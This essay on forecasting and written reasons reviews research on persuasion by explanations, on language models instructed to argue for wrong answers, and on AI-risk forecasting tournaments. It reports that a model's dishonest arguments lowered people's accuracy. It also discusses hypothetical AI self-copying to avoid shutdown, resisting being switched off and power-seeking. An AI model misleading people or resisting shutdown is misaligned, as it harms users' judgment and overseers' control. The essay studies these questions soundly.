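Wrong answers spread about as much with explanations as without them, so hearing a bad argument did not put listeners off a bad answer. In the current version of the paper, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026) report the same asymmetry but write that explanations improve average accuracy "somewhat", where the earlier abstract had "strongly". The more cautious word suits the extra gain of about three and a half percentage points.

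Listeners responded mainly to what the speakers said. Among people who had started out wrong, reading a transcript gave 62 percent of the benefit of hearing the recording. Learning the speaker's confidence as a number, without an explanation, had no significant effect. Listeners imitated men and more educated speakers more often and Black speakers less often, but this did not explain why right explanations worked better than wrong ones.

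Part of the explanation is that speakers with the right answer had better arguments. Of the listeners who could learn something, 56 percent heard a sound argument. Of those who could be misled, 5 percent heard a sound argument and 51 percent heard a fallacious one. On the question about investment funds, for example, 57 percent of the explanations for the wrong answer included the claim that active funds can react quickly to the market. This claim was one of the most persuasive on that question and raised imitation by more than 20 percentage points.

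Graeber and colleagues estimate, however, that the quality of the arguments accounts for at most a quarter of the asymmetry, while what they call richness accounts for about 60 percent. They measured richness by having a language model score each explanation for detail, structure and nuance. Explanations of right answers scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than explanations of wrong ones. An explanation one standard deviation richer was associated with 11.8 percentage points more imitation.

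These listeners seem to have largely shared the tournament raters' preference for long, factual rationales. That preference served the listeners well because someone who understands compound interest has more to say about it than someone who is guessing. In a geopolitical forecast, however, a writer who turns out to be wrong may know just as much as one who turns out to be right. Graeber and colleagues also warn about speakers who want to persuade, noting that conspiracy theories can offer very rich explanations.

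### How reasons change the reading of a number

Flugstad and Windschitl (2003), in *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, found that when people receive a probability and a rationale together, the rationale influences how they interpret the probability.

In one experiment, 126 students were asked to imagine that they needed surgery on a duct near the gall bladder. A doctor described five factors that affected the risk. For half the students, four factors were good and one was bad. For the other half, one was good and four were bad. The doctor then said that, "given all these factors", the chance of failure was either 10 or 20 percent. The students rated their optimism from 1 to 9.

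| | 10% chance of failure | 20% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly good factors | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Mostly bad factors | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Doubling the risk lowered optimism by about half a point, or 0.34 standard deviations. Changing the tone of the reasons changed it by more than a point, or 0.81 standard deviations. Students given favorable reasons and a 20 percent risk were more optimistic than students given unfavorable reasons and a 10 percent risk, though this difference could be due to chance. The doctor's figure already included the five factors, so the students were in effect counting them twice.

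In a second experiment, with a 15 percent risk, the tone of the reasons still had a clear effect, even though 236 of 240 students remembered the number correctly afterwards. The effect held even when the doctor had told them whether their chances were better or worse than other patients'. In a third experiment, a 30 percent risk seemed worse when the doctor attributed it to three possible complications (average optimism 4.2) than when the doctor attributed it to one (about 4.9).

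The participants were students imagining an operation, and the main question was about how they would feel. The evidence on choices is weaker. Students given reasons to expect a bad outcome were more interested in an expensive alternative treatment in the first experiment, but not clearly so in the second. Still, the effect could cause problems for anyone who asks experts why they might be wrong. Giving such reasons may improve the expert's own calibration, but a manager who reads "20 percent" followed by four ways a strike could break out may react as if the expert had said 35 percent.

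Even a single phrase can have this effect. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) described asking people about two forecasters. One had said it was "possible" that the oil price would rise to a given level, and the other had said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached that level and asked who had been more right. Two thirds chose the first forecaster, whose positive wording pointed towards what happened.

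Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity, but don't always make a forecaster more credible. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found in two experiments that when forecasters gave an event a low probability, those who used numbers were more credible if it happened, and those who used words were more credible if it didn't. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Words also conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and numbers did the opposite.

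### Explanations from language models

Language models can attach a fluent explanation to any answer, and researchers can easily remove it to measure its effect. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations led people to follow a model's predictions more often but did not make their answers more accurate, even though participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Of the people who read persuasive explanations, 23 percent were more accurate than the model, compared with 30 percent of those who saw its predictions alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

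*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode 40.0 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Such a result can improve decisions without making anyone better at spotting errors. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, accepting correct advice 4.7 points more often and wrong advice 2.3 points more often raises accuracy by about 2.6 points. Anything else that made people trust the model more, including a false claim about its track record, would have much the same effect.

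Results were much better on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only a model's answers got 48.5 percent right. With the model's explanations, they got 72.5 percent, more than the model's own 60 percent. They accepted 89.2 percent of its correct answers but corrected only 47.5 percent of its wrong ones, which was still more than with any other kind of help in the study. An LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation against the question.

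People may also undervalue explanations that would help them. In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and improved their decisions.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made users more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Users generally overestimated how often the model was right. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

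#### Models that argue for a wrong answer

In these experiments the models explained their actual predictions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which answer to argue for. People took a ten-question quiz that included some forecasting questions, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either Claude or a person who earned money for persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer on a random half of the questions and the wrong one on the rest.

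| | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for a falsehood | 55.1% | 62.4% |
| Correct answers when people worked alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude's honest arguments were somewhat more persuasive than its dishonest ones. The honest arguments corrected about 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong, and the dishonest ones reversed about 22 percent of those that would have been right. But more answers would have been right than wrong without Claude, so the dishonest arguments had more answers to reverse. Averaged over both kinds of argument, people who talked to Claude got 68.8 percent right, slightly less than people who talked to no one. At these rates, talking to Claude would improve accuracy only if it argued for the truth more than about 55 percent of the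 time.

Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for people. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, Claude's use of emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally" best explained its persuasive advantage. Cautious words such as "maybe" did not measurably reduce compliance. This part of the study was exploratory. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also used more emphatic words than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Still, the finding about emphatic words matches the tournament raters' failure to penalise extreme confidence.

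In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people hold five conversations with a model about tricky questions in physics, logic and probability. In the first four, the model argued always for the truth, always for a falsehood, or for each half the time. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant on a question they had felt unsure about.

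In their first experiment, participants were told the right answer after each conversation. By the end, the model that had always been right persuaded 95 percent of participants, and the one that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61 percent. False answers persuaded 82 percent of people and true ones 76 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were no more accurate after the last conversation, with 51 percent correct before it and 47 percent after.

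Without that feedback, people did not learn whom to trust, and across the experiments a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a consistently right one. The right model was more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, and only in conversation. Perhaps people need some knowledge of their own to recognize a false argument. Jones and colleagues also note that earlier research found people rely more on human advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy, but most of that research used advice in simple formats, such as a number or a choice between two options.

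### When persuasion tracks accuracy

Whether readers follow accurate reasons depends largely on whether people who are wrong can explain themselves as well as people who are right. Graeber's speakers wanted their listeners to get the answer right, and those who were mistaken had less to say and worse arguments. The models in the experiments by Liu and by Jones were told to win and could write fluently for either side.

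Experts on a port strike are closer to Graeber's speakers in their motives, but a reader can't tell them apart as easily. All of them know the industry, and the one who turns out to be wrong could have written the most detailed page. For uncertain events, detailed reasons mainly show effort and general knowledge. That may be why ratings in the tournament were a fair guide to which forecasters were accurate, but a very poor guide to the accuracy of single forecasts.

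A reader can do better by checking the rationale's claims about, for example, the union halls or the strike rate at similar ports. It is much harder to check whether the members are angry enough to walk out, and a longer or more emphatic description of their anger does not make it easier. The manager would do well to give the most weight to reasons that hold up when checked, and to treat an unhedged "will" or "will not" as a mild warning.

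Quick outcomes also help readers tell accurate reasons from merely persuasive ones. A company that buys weekly forecasts of port delays can learn within a year whose explanations to trust, and can correct its own preference for long ones. Readers of a forecast about 2050 have to decide before they can learn from the outcome.

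## Did arguing about AI risk change or improve the forecasts?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and encouraged them to persuade one another. The superforecasters had shown their accuracy mostly on questions about the next year or two.

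Some of the tournament's questions were about the next few years and others about 2050 or 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had explained that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the distant questions because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. The working paper lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reverses the two figures. This is probably a mistake, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk.

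The participants went through four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts.
3. The organisers combined the two groups into mixed teams.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and everyone gave final forecasts.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on the short-run questions once they knew the outcomes. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say. For example, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent might predict that the typical expert will say 4 percent and the typical superforecaster 0.5 percent. The closer those two predictions are to the groups' actual forecasts, the higher the score. The organisers also offered prizes for good rationales, meant to reward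 arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to learn what the other side thinks, but no reason to agree with it. A forecaster who predicted both groups' estimates well could keep their own estimate unchanged without lowering their score.

### Four months of discussion

The questions defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Hadshar reports the median forecasts from the end of the tournament.

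| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

About 30 AI experts answered these questions. The groups disagreed about other dangers too, but less. For nuclear war they were closest.

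The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and despite financial incentives to persuade others. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that neither side changed the other's views much.

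The superforecasters' answers to two questions converged somewhat over the tournament. On when an AI system would first pass a set of tests that included a two-hour conversation with a sceptical judge, the standard deviation of their answers fell by 38 percent, while that of the AI experts' answers rose by 35 percent. On when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, the standard deviation fell by 42 percent among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person could have caused either rise. The superforecasters' figures are more reliable, and they look like the ordinary convergence of a Delphi panel, except that it did not extend to the AI experts.

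### What the two sides argued

Each team summarized the arguments its members had made. Hadshar's collection of these summaries covers both the catastrophe and extinction questions.

| Point in dispute | For a lower forecast | For a higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI become powerful enough in time? | Current methods may need a new breakthrough, and earlier predictions of advanced AI failed | Recent progress has been fast, often faster than experts predicted |
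| Could it kill so many people? | People live everywhere, adapt well and would fight back | It could use pathogens, nuclear weapons or technology nobody has thought of |
| Would it have a reason to? | It need not be hostile, and there are more resources in space | It might stop people from switching it off, or use up what they need to live |
| Will its goals be safe? | Safety research is growing, and AI can help with it | Safety research lags behind, and developers may get only a few attempts |
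| Will people give it control? | They will see the danger and regulate | Handing over control will be efficient, and armed forces want faster decisions |

Those who expected trouble also argued that AI could improve itself, and so become dangerous before anyone had time to react.

One team argued that an AI trying to protect itself would have no reason to hunt down the roughly two million people who live in the Sahara, or the world's uncontacted peoples, who number about ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. This is a sensible argument about extinction, but it has almost no bearing on a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity. If it were the main cause of the disagreement, the two groups should have been much closer on catastrophe, but the experts' median was still nearly six times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for extinction.

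Disagreement about how soon powerful AI will arrive does not explain the gap either. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' under this assumption, compared with nine times without it.

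The answers to that survey were not very consistent, though. When the question instead assumed a year of AI-driven economic growth above 15 percent, the experts' figure was only 3 percent, three times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters also put the chance of such growth at 3.75 percent by 2070 but 3 percent by 2100, although the chance cannot be lower by the later date. In a separate test on the public, the organisers found that a question's format can greatly affect estimates of such small probabilities.

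The teams' summaries record which arguments came up, but not how much each one changed anyone's forecast. One team mistakenly listed the idea that AI might cool the planet to suit its computers among the reasons for a lower forecast.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the accuracy check it published that September. Four of the questions were about AI performance on tests of school and university skills. Three of these used MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold level there in July 2025.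 The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters expected even less than the experts. If each result is treated as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score on the four is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. The four results are not independent tests, because all of them followed from the rapid improvement of language models. A forecaster who misjudged that improvement would have been wrong on all four.

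On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

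The superforecasters therefore expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

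Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

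These results don't show whether the arguments helped. The tournament had no comparison group that forecast for four months without discussion, and the gain from taking the median is what one would expect from averaging alone.

### Could a reader have seen the mistakes coming?

The evidence is mixed on whether the rationales for the worst forecasts contained visible errors. If they did, a careful reader could have corrected the numbers without waiting for 2025.

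At least one rationale on the MATH question contained the right warning. In their first forecasts for 2024, superforecasters typically put the chance of a score above 55 percent at only one in twenty. In July 2022, at about the time those forecasts were due, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7 to 50 percent. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, says the forecasts were low because forecasters failed to anticipate Minerva, but adds that some may have run out of time.

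Later in the tournament, a participant wrote that an earlier group of forecasters had predicted a MATH score of 12.7 percent for mid-2022, when the true figure was 50.3, and warned against underestimating progress again. The superforecasters raised their forecasts, but probably because of Minerva itself rather than this argument, and their final forecasts still gave the actual result only a 9.3 percent chance. A manager trying to predict MATH scores would have done better to read that one rationale than to rely on the group's median.

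The errors are easier to see in the rationales on another question, the cost of the largest AI training run. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million and the experts' (including experts on other subjects) was $60 million. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $60 million. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, quotes the teams' reasons:

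- Training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years.
- Technology companies were cutting their budgets.
- Good text was running out, so GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a model from earlier in 2022.
- The recent spending might have been "just researchers showing off".

One team noted that an older, very steep trend would have put the cost at $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies could pay. This is a good reason to reject that trend but not to expect hardly any growth, since the team's own figures allowed for a wide range of growth rates in between. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year up to 2050, whereas Epoch AI's range, based on past growth, was 34 to 91 percent.

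Discussion did change some forecasts here. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down, while the superforecasters went up a little. The experts' first answers were closer to the truth, so most of this movement was in the wrong direction. This is the clearest case in the tournament of people changing their forecasts for reasons that turned out to be bad.

Other participants wrote opposing reasons: wealthy companies were competing to sell AI, and China and the United States might race each other. A reader in 2022 would have had to choose between these reasons and the budget cuts, though both were true. But the reader could have noticed that several of the low forecasts departed from a long trend because of one or two years' news.

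The same pattern appeared in the question on how efficiently software learns to recognise images. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, but some of the lowest forecasts were based on the assumption that nobody would work on it further, and one team wrote that stagnation was perhaps as plausible as continued exponential growth.

A later survey provides similar evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a few dozen rationales for forecasts about Cybench, a test of computer-hacking skills. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Many respondents wrote that the test was hard but did not extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because these would attract scrutiny.

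Asking whether each rationale explained why the trend should break would have caught several of these errors. The trend rule did well in the accuracy check, which suggests that the question is worth asking in general. But this advice relies on hindsight, and forecasters in 2022 could point to earlier decades in which predictions of rapid AI progress had failed.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to believe about 2100?

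The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use the short-run questions to judge the long-run forecasts as they had hoped to. If the people who were right about 2024 had also given low estimates of extinction, for example, that would have been a reason to prefer low estimates.

This rules out a strong relation but not a weak one. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15, and luck in the 38 outcomes would make any true relation look weaker. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may not carry over to AI. Cooke's method has the same problem when its seed questions come from a neighbouring subject.

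On the AI questions alone, the group that gave lower risk estimates also underestimated progress more than the experts did. This is weak evidence for trusting the experts' risk estimates, because it compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways, and because people who can predict how fast AI will improve may not be able to predict whether it will kill people.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, seem to support lower estimates of the risk. Among the fifth of AI experts with the best scores, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts. Among the best fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters.

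The first of those figures comes from five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot. Their ability to predict each other's views is weak evidence that they can predict what will happen in 2100.

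### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Perhaps the two sides had not argued for long enough or about the right things. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

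| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts. The institute had also chosen people for their extreme views, and extreme answers tend to become a little more moderate when people are asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them.

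The gap between the groups shrank only slightly, in odds as well as in percentage points. Odds are a useful check because percentage points can hide movement near zero. An argument that tripled a sceptic's odds would raise the forecast from 0.12 to 0.36 percent, which would hardly narrow the gap in percentage points. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. On a log-odds scale, where equally strong evidence moves any forecast by the same amount, the gap shrank by 8 percent.

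#### The search for cruxes

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would bring two people's forecasts closer together, and the institute wanted ones that would have an answer by 2030. For example, a crux could be whether independent evaluators will find, by 2030, that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
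| Chance that evaluators find this | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 30% | 3% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |

The last row is calculated from the others. For the concerned person, it is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 17.5, or 25. The gap between the two people is now 24 points. If the evaluators find the capability, both people will raise their forecasts and the gap will widen to 27 points; otherwise, it will narrow to 17. If the chance of a discovery is 40 percent, halfway between the two people's estimates, the expected gap is 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17, or 21 points, so resolving the crux is expected to narrow the gap by 3 points.

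The expected gap shrinks only because the two people disagree about what the evaluators will find. If both gave the same chance of a discovery, the expected gap would stay at 24 points, because nobody can expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average.

This makes good short-run cruxes hard to find for AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Two people who make similar forecasts for 2030 cannot expect the events of that year to reduce their disagreement about 2100.

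The results of the collaboration fit this. For the median pair of participants, one from each side, their forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart. Resolving one of the best cruxes, whether an evaluation group such as METR would find dangerous capabilities like those in the example, was expected to close about 1.2 points of that gap, or 5 percent. Popular topics such as the economic effects of AI in the next few years were not strong cruxes.

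The two groups also found different questions informative, so settling one group's doubts would often not change the other's views. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways.

#### Where the two groups agreed

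Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95 percent of the economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median forecast of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. They also gave similar chances, 30 and 40 percent, that AI would have some very bad effect on humanity within the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or well-being.

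Concerned participants and sceptics disagreed about the pace of AI progress. The typical concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that the difficulty of robotics and many awkward tasks would slow AI down, and that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable system. When the question is about extinction by 2100, this difference in timing leads to a two-hundredfold difference in the odds.

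### Why did so few people change their minds?

Lack of effort plausibly explains part of the 2022 result. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One suspected that being on a team had made people stubborn. The discussion also covered dozens of questions, most of them not about AI.

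The second project removed most of these obstacles, but the gap remained. Its participants talked face to face on video, worked on a single subject, and afterwards summarised each other's arguments well enough to satisfy the organisers. The summaries had at least one lapse, as a reader of the results noticed. The concerned group's own summary began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out. Still, it seems unlikely that another 80 hours would have produced agreement.

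#### Different starting points

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. These comparison classes give completely different base rates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects all such comparisons because neither animal extinctions nor the industrial revolution, it argues, is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If that is right, the two groups had no common evidence for choosing between their comparison classes.

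The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One that the tournament's organisers cite, from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six. The first four are:

1. It will be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65 percent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that do not seek power than attractive ones that do (40 percent).
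4. Some will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 percent).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of all four, about 14 percent. Carlsmith's last two steps, that the power-seeking disempowers humanity and that this is an existential catastrophe, lower the total to about 5 percent. A sceptic who halves each of the first four probabilities gets less than 1 percent for those steps instead of 14. The disagreement would not look large at any single step, and no single discovery would resolve it, which may be another reason why the best cruxes closed so little of the gap.

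#### Bias, or a considered rejection?

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since no outcome would prove them wrong. It fits this suspicion that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and that they overestimated how worried the others were. But someone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it is much more capable than people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how much others agree is stronger evidence of this bias, though it doesn't show that the belief is wrong.

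Alternatively, participants may have understood the other side's reasons and found them weak. The sceptics' behaviour in the second project supports this. They could restate the theoretical arguments, said that such arguments did not persuade them, and named real-world demonstrations that would. Someone who only wanted to protect a belief would have less reason to say in advance what would change it. The concerned group said that several more years without dangerous capabilities would reassure them.

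One reader of the project argued that if an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. This objection has some force because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, but it is weaker now that the accuracy check has shown that superforecasters with good records in geopolitics still underestimated AI. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to rely on theory, since precedent by definition counts against the prediction. The concerned group may therefore have used long arguments out of necessity rather than any special fondness for them.

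On balance, I would not blame laziness or misunderstanding for most of the disagreement.

The second project makes both explanations unlikely. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust theory when there is no precedent. The institute has suggested checking whether people who trust arguments with many steps are more or less accurate on questions whose answers become known. This would provide some evidence about which side's way of reasoning has worked better on other questions, though it would not settle the risk of extinction by 2100.

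## What do written reasons show that averages in AI surveys hide?

The average from an AI survey can depend heavily on how the researchers worded the question. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent. Others answered in the form "1 in X", guided by examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, and their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

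The organisers changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Percentages may encourage people to pick a whole number from 1 to 99, while a list of very rare events may lead them to think in terms of odds of one in millions. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to such cues than the public, but an effect one sixth as large on a log scale would still change an estimate almost tenfold, which is more than the gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians for extinction caused by AI. Both groups answered in the same format, so the format can't explain why they disagreed, but it makes the level of both medians uncertain.

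Surveys of machine learning researchers have similar problems. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, and their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first.

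The same survey asked about extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, in more than one way. The median probability was 5 percent that AI would cause it and 10 percent that it would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely.

The numbers alone don't explain these gaps. A researcher who reads "every occupation" may picture a judge or a nursery teacher and think that people would refuse to give such jobs to a machine, although the question is about what machines could do. If each respondent explained their answer in a sentence, their reasons would show whether many had misread the question this way.

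### A panel that collects reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected reasons alongside forecasts since June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and everyone's pay depends partly on accuracy.

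In the first three waves, the experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words. The experts wrote about 460,000 of these, averaging 92 words per rationale. That is about 5,000 rationales, or roughly one from each expert on each of the 18 questions.

For each question, the Forecasting Research Institute sorts the written reasons by theme and compares people who gave high forecasts with people who gave low ones. *Wave 2* (2025) does this for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that each carry a prize. The panel forecast whether AI would solve one or "substantially assist" in solving it. The median expert put the chance at 10 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30 percent or less and a quarter said 81 percent or more.

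Some of this was disagreement about AI. People with high forecasts cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. That problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. People with low forecasts replied that such problems need new concepts, which current AI could not supply.

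The rest was disagreement about the question. Forecasters who gave high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of human work as substantial assistance, while those who gave low ones tended to want a contribution that people could not have made without AI. Many of the low forecasters also pointed out that the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after a solution is published, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible.

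In September 2026, OpenAI published AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Two panellists with identical views about AI would date this success differently if one counted from publication and the other from the prize award.

On another question, a low number could reflect a high opinion of AI. Panellists forecast what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, judging by their abstracts. The experts' median was about 30 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 50. Some gave low figures because they doubted that AI would be reliable enough. Others expected scientists to use AI so routinely that, as with computers, nobody would bother to mention it.

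### Twenty-three percent of what?

LEAP's first wave described three ways that AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23 percent.

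The institute at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The pseudonymous writer titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that even someone who reasons perfectly can give a scenario one probability and expect a different share of the panel to choose it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 20 percent if it does not. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. This is the best answer when the organisers score the squared error, as LEAP does. If they scored the absolute error, the best answer would be 20 percent.

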